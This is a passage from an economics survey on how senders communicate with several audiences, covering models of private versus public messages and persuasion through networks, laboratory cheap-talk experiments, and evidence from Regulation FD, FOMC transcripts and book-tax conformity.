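| Above 3/4 | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the receivers infer, the sender gets 3 or more in at least one state, so exposure leaves him no worse off there than honesty would. In that state he would tailor his letters even if the receivers compared them 99% of the time. Without an outside penalty, he stays honest only if they are certain to compare the letters. If exposure also brought a fine of 18, a 10% chance of comparison would be enough.

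A fine for contradictions also gives the sender a reason to avoid contradictions without becoming honest. He might tell the director that the plant would benefit from some work, and the officer that he has found no reason to close it. Both statements could be true, so nobody could fine him for contradicting himself.

Comparing messages can still help receivers when it exposes no lie, because it combines what they know. In Titova's model, the challenger says only true things, but he would lose the voters on the right if they saw what he tells the voters on the left.

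Receivers can't detect a lie by comparing messages if the sender tells everyone the same lie. An adviser may want repair money from the director and extra maintenance staff from the officer. He will then tell both that a sound plant needs repair, so his letters to them will agree. If the director and officer understand his interests, they will give this agreement no weight. Otherwise, comparing the letters may make them more confident, since two letters look like two pieces of evidence even though one person wrote both.

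### When voters compare notes

Agreement between messages is stronger evidence if the sender would have told some of the receivers the truth. The promoter who wins every vote tells all 101 members when a project is good, but when it is bad she tells 51 of them that it is good and the other 50 that it is bad. A member who learns that anyone else heard "bad" therefore knows the project is bad.

Suppose five members compare messages about a bad project. For a member who heard "good", the chance that the other four did too is about ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. Five members who all heard "good" can put the chance that the project is good at about 95%, up from 34% before the promoter spoke. If the whole assembly compared messages in groups of five, a bad project would get only three or four votes on average.

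Even two friends who compare messages can defeat a bad project, because the sender has no votes to spare. About half the time, exactly one of them has been told that a bad project is good. Once they talk, that member votes against the project, and it fails by one vote.

But if the promoter knows about the friendship, she can always send the two friends the same message. She still lies to 51 members about every bad project, and she can choose the other recipients of the lie so that each member hears "good" about a bad project 51 times in 101, as before. Neither friend finds a contradiction and she wins every time, so comparison works much better against a sender who hasn't planned for it.

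### Partial comparison

In several models, the sender does plan for it. In the three that follow, the sender commits to a rule in advance and knows exactly who sees whose messages, and receivers always pass their messages on truthfully.

The smallest example is in Kerman and Tenev's *Persuading Communicating Voters* (2022). A chief executive wants a three-member board to hire a candidate. Each member initially thinks the candidate has a one-in-three chance of being good, and votes to hire if he comes to think the chance is at least one half. Two votes are enough. If the members don't talk, the chief executive can recommend a weak candidate to two randomly chosen members three quarters of the time, and to nobody the rest of the time. Overall, she gets her candidate 5/6 of the time.

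If two of the members compare messages, they have the same information and vote the same way. The third member cannot pass the proposal without them, so the chief executive has to persuade the pair as if they were one person. Her chance of success falls to 2/3, the same as with a public message.

More comparison does not always hurt the sender, however. In an example from Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, a software company sends reports to nine clients and needs five of them to adopt a product. They initially think there is a one-in-three chance that the product is good, and each adopts it if he thinks the chance is at least one half. The company's best chance of success depends on who sees whose reports:

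| Who compares reports | Links between clients | Chance of success | Chance of success if the product is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 14/15 | 90% |
| Four separate pairs, with one client left over | 4 | 8/9 | 83% |
| A circle, in which each client sees both neighbours' reports | 9 | 14/15 | 90% |
| Everybody | 36 | 2/3 | 50% |

The pairs make it harder for the company to win exactly five clients, because it wins or loses both clients in a pair together. If the product is bad, its best plan is to persuade two pairs and the single client half the time, three pairs a third of the time, and nobody otherwise. When it persuades three pairs, it wins one more client than it needs. Each client stops believing recommendations if he gets a false one more than half the time when the product is bad, so the company succeeds less often than if it never had to persuade more than five.

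In the circle, clients see more reports than they do in pairs, but no two clients see the same ones. The company can again lead them to different conclusions, and it does as well as if they never compared reports. The clients do worse, because they are more likely to adopt a bad product together.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) found in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that shared messages restrict the sender only if one receiver sees everything that another sees. Otherwise, she can achieve anything she could with private messages, regardless of what she and the receivers want.

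The proof uses a method from cryptography called *secret sharing*. Number the clients around the circle, and suppose the company wants to tell something to client 2 alone. It scrambles the message with two random keys, then puts the scrambled message in report 2 and one key in each of reports 1 and 3. Client 2 sees all three reports and can decode the message. Clients 1 and 3 see the scrambled message but only one key each, and nobody else sees the scrambled message at all. The reports contain no contradictions for anyone to find, because each part looks random by itself. (A code isn't always necessary. Kerman and colleagues found a plan for the circle that uses only two ordinary messages.)

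The condition can hold even when each receiver sees most of the messages. If each of the nine clients saw his own report and those of the three nearest clients on either side, he would see seven of the nine reports. But each client would miss a different two, so the company would still succeed 14/15 of the time. The promoter can also speak privately to 101 members with nine newsletters instead of 101 sealed letters, if each member reads a different set of four. This works because there are 126 such sets and none contains another.

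These results depend on how far the messages travel. In the circle, clients share their own reports but do not forward their neighbours'. Galperti and Perego (2025), in *Games with information constraints*, assume instead that information travels along every available path. If the clients in the circle forwarded everything, all the reports would become public and the company's chance of success would fall to 2/3. Even under this assumption, they find that an extra link can help or hurt the sender. It gives some people more information about what others know, but it can also give the sender another route to someone, and therefore more privacy.

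Such plans work only if the sender knows the whole network and the receivers can interpret combinations of reports. Babichenko and colleagues also show that, for some fairly simple goals, no efficient method can find the sender's best plan in every pattern of shared channels unless P = NP, although the problem is easy when messages are entirely public or entirely private. Some networks do restrict the sender. Kerman and Tenev find that she cannot do as well as she could with private messages if one receiver sees everybody's messages and the others see only his and their own, because the central receiver is too hard to persuade.

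If comparison cost them nothing, the nine clients would do best to share all their reports with each other. They would still adopt a bad product half the time, because the company could send them all the same exaggerated report.

### A conversation that an observer understands

Publicity is supposed to help listeners by letting them hear everything. But a listener can hear and understand every word and still not learn what he wants to know. Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025), in *Subversive Conversations*, study two people with common interests who each know part of what they need for a decision. They have to talk in front of an observer whose interests partly conflict with theirs and who may object to what they decide. (Their "subversive" conversations are unrelated to the case that Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.)

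Their simplest example concerns a mining project. An economic manager knows its benefit and an environmental manager knows its cost. Each figure is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1, so there are nine equally likely projects:

| | Cost 0 | Cost ½ | Cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 0 | Mediocre | Bad | Bad |
| Benefit ½ | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
| Benefit 1 | Good | Good | Mediocre |

The managers want to accept good and mediocre projects. The public wants only good ones, but it will not object to a project that has at least an even chance of being good.

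If the managers could talk in secret, one would tell the other her figure and they would make the decision they both wanted. This can go wrong in public. If the economic manager announces that the benefit is 0 and her colleague then accepts the project, everybody knows that the cost is also 0 and the project is only mediocre.

They can avoid this by talking in a different order. If the benefit is ½, the economic manager says so, and her colleague accepts the project unless the cost is 1. If the benefit is 0 or 1, she says only, "What do you think?" Her colleague accepts the project if the cost is 0, and otherwise replies that the cost is not low. She then accepts it if the benefit is 1 and rejects it if the benefit is 0. The conversation can end in five ways:

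| What the public hears | Decision | Projects that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is medium; the cost is high | Reject | One bad |
| The benefit is medium; the cost is not high | Accept | One good, one mediocre |
| "What do you think?"; the cost is low | Accept | One good, one mediocre |
| "What do you think?"; the cost is not low; the benefit is low | Reject | Two bad |
| "What do you think?"; the cost is not low; the benefit is high | Accept | One good, one mediocre |

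The managers accept every project they want and reject every bad one. When they accept a project, the public considers it equally likely to be good or mediocre and does not object. Only one of the managers knows which it is, and that manager does not need to say so. Neither manager lies or uses a code, and neither has a reason to depart from the plan, because it gives them both what they want.

The public gains nothing from hearing them. Suppose it gains 1 from each good project that the managers accept and loses 1 from each mediocre one. The gains and losses cancel out, so the public does no better than if it had blocked everything. If it knew the benefit and cost of every project, it would accept only the three good ones and get 1/3 on average.

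The managers succeed because their interests are close enough to the public's. Half of the projects they want are good, which is just enough for the public to accept them. If the public required a 60% chance that a project is good, no conversation could persuade it to accept all of these projects.

### Longer conversations and dead ends

The method also works with more detailed information. In a 2021 version of the paper, Antic and colleagues let the benefit and the cost each take any value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The public wants a project only if its benefit is at least as high as its cost. The managers are more lenient, and may even want to accept everything.

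Suppose the benefit is 0.3. The economic manager says it is either 0.3 or 0.7. If the cost is between these figures, say 0.5, the environmental manager reveals it and she decides. If she accepts the project, the public knows the cost is 0.5 but considers the benefit equally likely to be below or above it.

If the cost lies outside the range, the environmental manager says only that it does. She then reveals that the benefit is 0.3, and he decides. If he accepts the project, the cost may be below 0.3, which would suit the public, or above 0.7, which would not. These two ranges are equally wide, so again the public has no grounds to object.

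The same four-step conversation works whatever the benefit and however lenient the managers are, so they can adopt it as a routine even if the public doesn't know how far their interests differ from its own. Antic and colleagues suggest that hiring committees could preserve a bias in a similar way, even if they have to document their discussions.

When there are fewer possibilities to combine, the managers can fail to get the decision they want, however likely good news is. Suppose the benefit and the cost can each be only favourable or unfavourable. The managers want a project if at least one is favourable, and the public wants it only if both are. To be sure that they should reject a project, the managers must establish that both pieces of news are bad, so one manager must be the first to establish that hers is. If her colleague then turns out to have good news, the managers will want to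 accept the project, but the public will know that it doesn't want it.

Because of this, the managers can be worse off when each has only part of the information. If each piece of news is favourable 80% of the time, two thirds of the projects they want also suit the public. A single manager who knew both pieces could announce her decision without giving a reason, and the public would not object. Two managers who have to inform each other in public can't do this.

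When good news is less common, dividing knowledge between the managers can help them instead. If each piece of news is favourable half the time, the public wants only a third of the projects the managers want, so it would object whenever a fully informed manager accepted one. But the managers can let the one who knows only the benefit decide alone, and she can accept the project whenever the benefit is favourable. The public knows she hasn't learned the cost, so it still puts the chance of a favourable cost at one half, which is high enough for it to accept her decision.

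The observer can object to the decision, but he cannot interrupt, ask questions or limit how long the managers talk. In the 2021 version's model with a fixed degree of leniency, the managers need at least three steps to get their way whenever they have some conflict with the public but would still reject some projects. A rule that let one manager make a statement and the other decide would therefore stop them from always getting their way. Letting the observer question both managers afterwards would also stop this, if he could check their answers. In the mining example, the public would learn more from the economic and environmental studies than from a complete transcript of the meeting.

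## Laboratory experiments with human senders and receivers

Senders in these models lie whenever they benefit from it, and receivers work out when that is, but people in laboratories do neither consistently. In cheap-talk experiments with one sender and one receiver, senders typically reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, and receivers often believe more than they should. This might be partly because most experimenters let the sender choose only from a short list of messages. The experiment in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* let senders write freely, and they still exaggerated and revealed more information than the theory predicts.

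Making messages public can do less to increase honesty if senders already tell the truth in private, but it can prevent more deception if receivers tend to believe private lies.

### One public message in the five cases

Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases with 48 Princeton students. A coin toss determined the state. The sender saw the result and reported heads or tails, truthfully or not. Each receiver then chose between two actions. For the first 18 rounds, each sender had one receiver, and for the next 20, each had two and sent them the same message. A computer formed new groups and reassigned the roles every round, and the players knew which payoffs applied.

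Each public game combined two of the one-receiver games. In the mutual-discipline game, a receiver earned 10 points for the correct action and nothing for the wrong one. The sender's points were as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver 1 acts correctly | 0 | 30 |
| Receiver 1 acts wrongly | 10 | 10 |
| Receiver 2 acts correctly | 30 | 0 |
| Receiver 2 acts wrongly | 10 | 10 |
| Both act correctly | 30 | 30 |
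| Both act wrongly | 20 | 20 |

The sender wants Receiver 1 to think the coin shows tails and Receiver 2 to think it shows heads, whatever it actually shows. If both receivers believe a public message, the sender earns 10 points (40 cents) more by telling the truth than by lying.

Where honesty is impossible, the theory predicts that half the messages will be true, because a sender who ignores the coin is right half the time. Receivers should ignore the message, so half the time they will act as if they believed it. Where honesty is possible, every message should be true and receivers should always act as if they believed it, provided the players reach the honest equilibrium.

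| Case | Receiver's interests | True messages, one receiver | True messages, public | Receiver believes, one receiver | Receiver believes, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Both share the sender's | 96–97% | 100% | 97% | 97–98% |
| One-sided discipline | Shares the sender's | 96% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | Opposed | 72% | 92% | 56% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | Opposed if heads | 43% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
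| Mutual discipline | Opposed if tails | 63% | 94% | 85% | 92% |
| Subversion | Shares the sender's | 97% | 80% | 97% | 22% |
| Subversion | Opposed | 72% | 80% | 56% | 69% |
| No communication | Both opposed | 63–72% | 56% | 56–57% | 55–70% |

The mutual-discipline result is close to the prediction. Senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% in the matching one-receiver games. Receivers believed more than 80% of the private messages, so publicity changed senders' behavior more than receivers'. Assuming receivers believed true and false messages equally often, they chose correctly 46% and 59% of the time in the one-receiver games and nearly 90% of the time in public.

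Battaglini and Makarov suggest that receivers were so trusting in those two private games because the conflict arises in only one state, which makes it easy to miss. When the conflict was obvious, receivers believed just 56% of messages, but many senders were still honest. At that level of trust, a lie earned the sender only about 7 cents more than the truth on average.

Every session began with the one-receiver games, so practice could explain some of the difference between private and public messages. But Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in those games, and practice alone would not easily explain why honesty rose under mutual discipline and fell under subversion.

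### Where the predictions fail

Subversion reduced the share of true messages from 97% to 80%, much less than the fall to 50% that the theory predicts. If both receivers believe the sender in this game, a lie earns him only 5 points, or 20 cents, more than the truth, so even a mild dislike of lying might keep him honest.

The largest error came from receivers in the one-sided discipline game. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the opposed receiver believed them only 17% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov attribute this to receivers focusing on their own conflict with the sender and partly neglecting the other receiver, whose presence gives the sender a reason to be honest.

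Neglect explains why these receivers were suspicious, but not why they were so much more suspicious in public than in private. Opposed receivers believed 56% of messages when they were alone with the sender, but in public they did the opposite of what the message implied 83% of the time. Since most messages were true, they chose correctly only about 22% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random.

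Neglect does not fit the subversion game either. If the receiver who shares the sender's interests had overlooked the opposed receiver, she would have kept trusting the sender. Instead, her trust fell from 97% to 22%, although four in five messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov count this as support for the theory because trust fell as predicted, but the theory predicts that she will ignore the message, not act against it.

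Receivers improved with practice, and they learned fastest where their own conflict with the sender gave a misleading picture of the whole game. Battaglini and Makarov's estimates imply that, for the receivers most prone to this mistake, the extra error rate fell from about 59 percentage points in the first public round to 23 in the twentieth. Participants had little direct experience to learn from, since they played the opposed receiver in the one-sided discipline game only 1.3 times on average.

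Some people seem to be honest or trusting by disposition. In the public rounds, 38% of senders told the truth at least 80% of the time both in games with an honest equilibrium and in games without one. This classification is rough, because participants sent on average fewer than three messages each in the games without an honest equilibrium. The published version of the study (2014) also reports that Battaglini and Makarov found people who were systematically truthful as senders and trusting as receivers.

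### Senders who can contradict themselves

Battaglini and Makarov compared private messages to one receiver with public messages to two, so they changed the number of receivers along with publicity. Their results do not show how people behave when they can send contradictory messages to two receivers at once. Some senders might enjoy that freedom, while others might find it harder to lie when they can see both messages together.

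In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) had the same people communicate under different arrangements, including privately with two receivers. They found that public messages disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts.

The researchers analysed the participants' reasoning with a *level-k* model, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. In a typical version, a level-0 sender tells the truth, a level-1 receiver expects this and believes the sender, and a higher-level sender exploits that belief. Participants reasoned at a lower level when communication was public. To the researchers' surprise, they reasoned at a higher level when they wrote privately to two receivers than when they wrote to one. The one-receiver game may therefore be a poor substitute for private communication with several people.

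In *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness*, Van Gils, Müller and Prüfer (2026) compared public messages with separate messages sent at the same time. Each laboratory electorate had two majority voters and one minority voter. There were two equally likely states, and in each the majority and minority wanted opposite parties. The sender knew the state and shared the majority's interests two thirds of the time and the minority's otherwise. He earned 30 points for each vote for his preferred party, 10 for each vote for the other party and 20 for each abstention.

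If everyone believes a public message, a sender on the majority's side earns 70 points by telling the truth and 50 by lying. Under one-sided discipline, as in this case, speaking publicly gives him a reason to be honest with the minority voter, whose interests oppose his. A sender on the minority's side earns 50 points by telling the truth and 70 by lying, so speaking publicly removes his reason to be honest with the minority voter, which is called subversion.

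The researchers ran versions in which voters knew whose side the sender was on and versions in which they did not. When they knew, publicity had the following effects (a voter counts as trusting if she voted as though the message were true):

| Sender's side | Voter | True messages, separate | True messages, public | Voter trusts, separate | Voter trusts, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 95% | 95% | 91% | 85% |
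| Majority | Minority | 54% | 94% | 41% | 85% |
| Minority | Majority | 65% | 72% | 42% | 32% |
| Minority | Minority | 93% | 72% | 81% | 54% |

Publicity made majority-side senders much more honest with minority voters, and the voters recognised this. Battaglini and Makarov's opposed receivers were in much the same position but failed to trust an honest sender. Practice is one likely reason for the difference, since Van Gils and colleagues had each group play 80 rounds, in two games of 40, and analysed only the last 20 rounds of each game.

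The bottom row shows that a minority-side sender was less truthful to the minority voter in public, and that the voter trusted him less. Honesty again fell less than the theory predicts, since 72% of his public messages were still true.

When voters did not know whose side the sender was on, making messages public raised majority-side senders' honesty toward minority voters from 60% to about 85%, but lowered minority-side senders' honesty toward the same voters from 70% to about 40%. These effects roughly cancelled out. A minority voter earned about 62 points per round with separate messages and 64 with public ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. She could always get 60 by abstaining. Her average rose to 77 only when messages were public and she knew the sender's interests.

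Publicity alone also made the majority's preferred party less likely to win. With a majority-side sender, that party won 72% of elections when messages were separate and 52% when they were public. Minority voters who received better information were more likely to vote for the other party, and more elections ended in a tie.

The main comparisons come from 144 participants who began with separate messages and an unknown sender. Van Gils and colleagues recruited another 288 for sessions that began differently, and the effects went in the same direction. But voters never saw the messages sent to others, so the experiment tests a rule that makes messages public and does not show what voters would do if they could compare private ones.

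### Receivers whose choices affect each other

Voters in that experiment earned points for their own votes, whoever won the election. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, studied receivers who compete. A firm knows whether its market is small, medium or large and sends one public message to two possible rivals. A rival earns 4 by staying out, always less by entering a small market, and always more by entering a large one. A medium market is worth entering only if the other rival stays out.

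The firm loses 2 for each rival that enters, whatever the size of the market. It therefore wants to tell both rivals that the market is small, even when it is large, and the theory predicts that its messages will convey no information.

Li and Peeters ran 50 rounds with each group of students, drawn from 216 in all. Some groups played with messages, some with no information about the market and some with full information. In the groups with messages, only 43% of messages were true, but they still conveyed something:

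| Message | Sent when small | Sent when medium | Sent when large | Rivals who entered | Rivals who should have entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 69% | 50% | 59% | 45% | 61% |
| "Medium" | 22% | 41% | 22% | 55% | 64% |
| "Large" | 10% | 10% | 19% | 81% | 100% |

The last column shows how often rivals would enter in equilibrium if they knew how senders actually behaved. Rivals noticed that the messages were informative, but they were too cautious about entering after every message. The number of entrants was right for the market 34% of the time with messages, 32% with no information and 80% with full information. A rival's average payoff was 4.14 with messages and 4.11 without, so rivals gained almost nothing from the senders' excess honesty.

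About a quarter of the lies were hard to explain because they made the market sound larger than it was, which was against the sender's interest. Li and Peeters found little sign of revenge for earlier lies, and suggest that some senders may have wanted to avoid looking like selfish liars. Li and Peeters did not test private messages, so their results cannot show whether publicity made a difference.

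Receivers' difficulties can also affect which channel a sender prefers. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested senders who commit to a rule for recommending an investment to two people. The investment is good in one state and bad in the other. In one version, each person gains more from investing if the other also invests, so public recommendations should persuade best. In the second version, each gains less if the other invests. Private recommendations should then work better, because the sender can encourage one person to invest and keep the other out.

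Public recommendations outperformed private ones by more than predicted in the first version, and the two did equally well in the second. People followed private recommendations less often and expected others to do the same. One reason Ziegler gives is that private recommendations are harder to interpret, because each person has to guess what the other was told. The other is that people seemed to dislike unequal treatment. Those who received bad advice privately, while the other person was told not to invest, became less willing to invest afterwards, but those who received the same advice publicly did not.

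This weakens the case for private schemes, which work well against committees in theory but depend on receivers following finely balanced recommendations. When human senders could choose the channel, they chose public recommendations in 55% of rounds. Their median choice of rule was the one that in theory served the sender best at the receivers' expense, whereas senders in cheap-talk experiments show restraint. Choosing a misleading rule in advance may feel less like lying than sending a false message.

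### Evidence and exposure

*The role of verifiability and privacy* (Ertac, Kockesen and Ozdemir, 2016) reports an experiment in which one participant gave two others feedback on their performance on a task. As the theory predicts, the feedback conveyed information only when it was verifiable, and it conveyed most when it was also private. Some senders nevertheless told the truth when it was certain to hurt them.

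A sender might also become more honest because someone knows who he is. Van de Ven and Villeval (2015), in *Dishonesty under scrutiny*, tested this in a game that French students played once. A sender told a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. One option gave the sender €5 and the receiver €15, and the other gave the sender €15 and the receiver €4. The receiver didn't know these amounts, but an observer knew them and saw the message. The observer earned €1 more if the receiver chose the option that was better for the sender.

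| Condition | Senders who lied |
|---|---|
| The observer does not know who the sender is | 45% |
| The sender stands up so that the observer can identify him | 47% |
| The sender and observer can chat first | 42% |
| The observer can tell the receiver about a lie | 58% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With about 31 senders in most conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or larger, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. But the chats give little sign of one. Participants discussed whether the receiver would believe the message and how to mislead her, and hardly mentioned right and wrong.

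Some senders in this game told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve them and choose the other option. To largely remove this motive, van de Ven and Villeval added a version with ten options, only one of which was good for the sender. The sender again had to stand up. In this version, 84% of senders lied when the observer stood to gain from a successful lie, and 83% lied when it would cost the observer €8.

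The threat of exposure may have encouraged some lies. Among senders who expected the receiver not to follow their message, 27% lied in the basic version and 55% lied when the observer could report them, although the groups were small. Van de Ven and Villeval suggest that these senders were leaving the decision to the observer. About half of the observers chose to report any lie. The game lasted one round, so a sender who lost the receiver's trust did not have to persuade her again.

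## Evidence from companies, central banks and diplomacy

Researchers study publicity outside the laboratory by looking for a rule or an event that changed who could hear a speaker. They compare what people said before and after the change, preferably also comparing them with a group that the change affected less.

### Companies and their favoured investors

Before 2000, an American company could tell a few analysts or large investors how its year was going before it told the market. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted that year, ended this. If a listed company gives such people material information (information that a reasonable investor would consider important), it must give it to the public at the same time. The regulator doesn't have to show that the company deceived anybody or that anyone traded on the information. But the company may still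 choose to tell nobody.

Companies could have had different reasons for speaking privately. A manager might want analysts to forecast low profits, so that the company can beat the forecast, but want investors to expect high ones. The rule might then bring mutual discipline, by making the company address both at once. If a manager could be honest with investors only while no competitor was listening, the rule might instead bring subversion.

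In *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, Wang (2007) developed a new measure of how much companies had been privately guiding analysts toward an earnings figure. She then examined why some companies had relied on private guidance, how the rule changed what they disclosed, and the economic consequences. Later researchers cite her for the finding that public earnings guidance became much more common after 2000.

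Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the empirical studies and found mixed results. A number of companies had expanded their public disclosures, and for the average company, outsiders seemed no less informed than before. For small companies and high-technology companies, however, the total amount of information in the market fell, which Koch and colleagues call an unintended "chilling effect".

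Competition is one possible reason for the chill. A young technology company may lose more than an established manufacturer if its rivals learn about its plans, and it can no longer explain them only to investors. But small companies may also have fallen silent because they lacked the staff to prepare public forecasts or feared lawsuits if a forecast proved wrong.

The rule's timing also makes its effects hard to isolate. It came into force in October 2000, while technology shares were falling, and Congress tightened accounting law in 2002. Technology companies might have said less in those years under any disclosure rule. Researchers can partly allow for this by using companies that had already opened their conference calls to everyone as a comparison group, since the rule changed little about who could listen to those calls. The comparison is imperfect because companies that chose open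 calls may have differed in other ways.

Going silent can hurt a company. The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of company directors, summarises a study of companies that stopped giving quarterly guidance, usually after poor results. Compared with other companies, they then lost analyst coverage, and the remaining analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. Later, 31% of the companies started giving guidance again. If companies stop when they have bad news, investors have a reason to treat silence as bad news, as in the unraveling argument. But analysts may also lose interest in a company because it is doing badly, so silence may not be what reduced the coverage.

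The rule also let managers keep sharing immaterial information in private, and Koch and colleagues report that selected analysts and investors continued to get it. Each detail is too minor to count as material, but an analyst can combine several into what the industry calls a mosaic. This arrangement looks more like Goltsman and Pavlov's public announcement followed by private detail than like a purely public channel. Comparisons of the years before and after 2000 therefore do not measure what would happen if companies could say nothing in private.

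### Rate-setters who learned that there were transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. All 19 join its discussions, but only twelve vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and the members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had also kept nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old, and members could expect it to do the same with future ones. It formalized this policy in 1995.

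This gave researchers a rare full record of conversations that the speakers had thought were private, along with a record of many of the same people talking when they expected the public to read their words. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members voiced less dissent from the chairman's proposals after 1993. They studied the deliberations as well as the votes because members often voiced objections and then voted with the chairman anyway.

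Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for a benefit as well as this cost. A member whose career depends on seeming competent has a reason to prepare more thoroughly if outsiders will read what she says, which Hansen and colleagues call a discipline effect. She also has a reason to avoid being the only person who is wrong. The discipline effect may lead her to learn more before she speaks, whereas the mutual discipline in Farrell and Gibbons's model makes a sender honest about what he already knows.

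The researchers compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving at the time. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, often from prepared remarks. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond. The table shows how much each member's contribution changed on average, and how much more it changed for an inexperienced member than for a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve. All changes are percentages of the average before November 1993.

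| | Economy: all members | Economy: extra change for the inexperienced | Policy: all members | Policy: extra change for the inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
| Statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | About +50% | +48% | About +50% | +78% |

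Members spoke less often but at greater length when they discussed policy, which suggests that they were reading prepared statements instead of arguing. The averages alone cannot show that publicity caused this, because the economy changed over those eight years, monetary economics was becoming more technical, and after 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections. The comparison between inexperienced and experienced members is more convincing, because these changes should have affected both groups, while newer members should respond more strongly to an outside audience because they have more to prove.

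In the discussion of the economy, inexperienced members cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than their colleagues, which suggests they had prepared more. When the committee turned to policy, they asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics.

Some of these results are stronger than others. Hansen and colleagues checked them by repeating the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when no such change occurred. The estimated extra use of numbers by inexperienced members in the discussion of the economy was again about 48%. This false effect was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to noise, but it makes the matching real result less convincing. Other signs of preparation did not appear in the check. For example, inexperienced members' use of data-related language rose by 24% relative to their colleagues' after the real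 change, but fell by a statistically insignificant 17% after the imaginary one.

The evidence that members suppressed disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they withdrew from the debate. Hansen and colleagues sorted the committee's language into 40 topics with an algorithm, then used the topics a member discussed to estimate how likely she was to agree with Greenspan. This probability rose by 3.5% for inexperienced members relative to experienced ones, but showed no clear change across all members. When they instead used the record of dissent that Meade and Stasavage had analysed, they found no significant difference between inexperienced and experienced members, though the estimate was in the same direction.

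Dissent on this committee is also rare for reasons that have little to do with transcripts. Gorodnichenko, an economist who has studied its historical debates, notes that its statements usually sound unanimous even though its members hold systematically different beliefs about how monetary policy works. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred policy change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. A member who expects to lose may see little point in objecting, regardless of who will read about it.

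Members might also have moved their arguments to unrecorded conversations. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan usually visited the other governors individually and told them which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer such conversations, so Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis without the governors. The extra fall in questions from inexperienced members grew from 52% to 81%. Private conversations with the chairman therefore do not seem to explain the main results, although the researchers cannot rule out other conversations between pairs of members.

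Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring how well the topics one member discussed predicted what others would discuss later. A member counted as more influential if influential colleagues took up her topics, much as search engines rank web pages. After 1993, inexperienced members' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by between 2% and 12% relative to that of experienced members, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Inexperienced members asked fewer questions and made fewer statements, but what they said seems to have carried more information. This evidence is indirect, because a topic can spread through a committee without improving its decisions, and the researchers do not claim that US monetary policy got better.

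They suggest that a central bank could get more of the benefits and fewer of the drawbacks by publishing only part of its discussions. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

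### One profit figure for investors and the tax authority

An American company calculates its profit twice, once for shareholders under accounting standards and once for the tax authority under tax law. The figures differ partly because the rules do, for example on how quickly a company may deduct the cost of a machine. But companies can also use their discretion to raise one figure and lower the other.

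After the accounting scandals and aggressive tax shelters of the early 2000s, some reformers proposed *book-tax conformity*, under which a company would report the same profit to its shareholders and the tax authority. A company that exaggerated its profit would pay tax on the excess, and one that understated its profit to save tax would have to show shareholders the lower figure. Companies would also need only one set of books. This reasoning is close to the argument for mutual discipline, although reports to a tax authority are not cheap talk.

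An invented example shows where the argument can fail. Suppose each of several companies has a true profit of 100, and its accountants could defend any figure from 90 to 110. With separate reports, each company tells shareholders 110 and the tax authority 90. If investors understand this, they can subtract 10 from every figure. If the law instead requires a single figure, a company reports 100 only if its two incentives happen to balance. Companies that care more about their share price still report 110 and pay the extra tax, while those that care more about tax report 90 to everyone. Unless investors know which companies are which, they can no longer correct the figures.

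If companies had to report the same profit to shareholders and tax authorities, investors would also lose the second figure. Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin (2005), in *Evidence for the Possible Information Loss of Conforming Book Income and Taxable Income*, examined how much information each figure gives investors alone and how much it adds to the other. They estimated that replacing the profit reported to shareholders with taxable profit would lose about half of the information. The estimate uses figures that companies produced under the existing rules, so it cannot show how they would report if one figure had to serve both audiences.

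Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, studied companies that had to switch from the cash method of calculating taxable profit, which counts a sale when the customer pays, to the accrual method, which counts it when the company earns the money. Accounts for shareholders generally use the accrual method too, so the companies' taxable profit became more like the profit they reported to shareholders. Their reported earnings then became less informative to investors than those of similar companies that the change did not affect.

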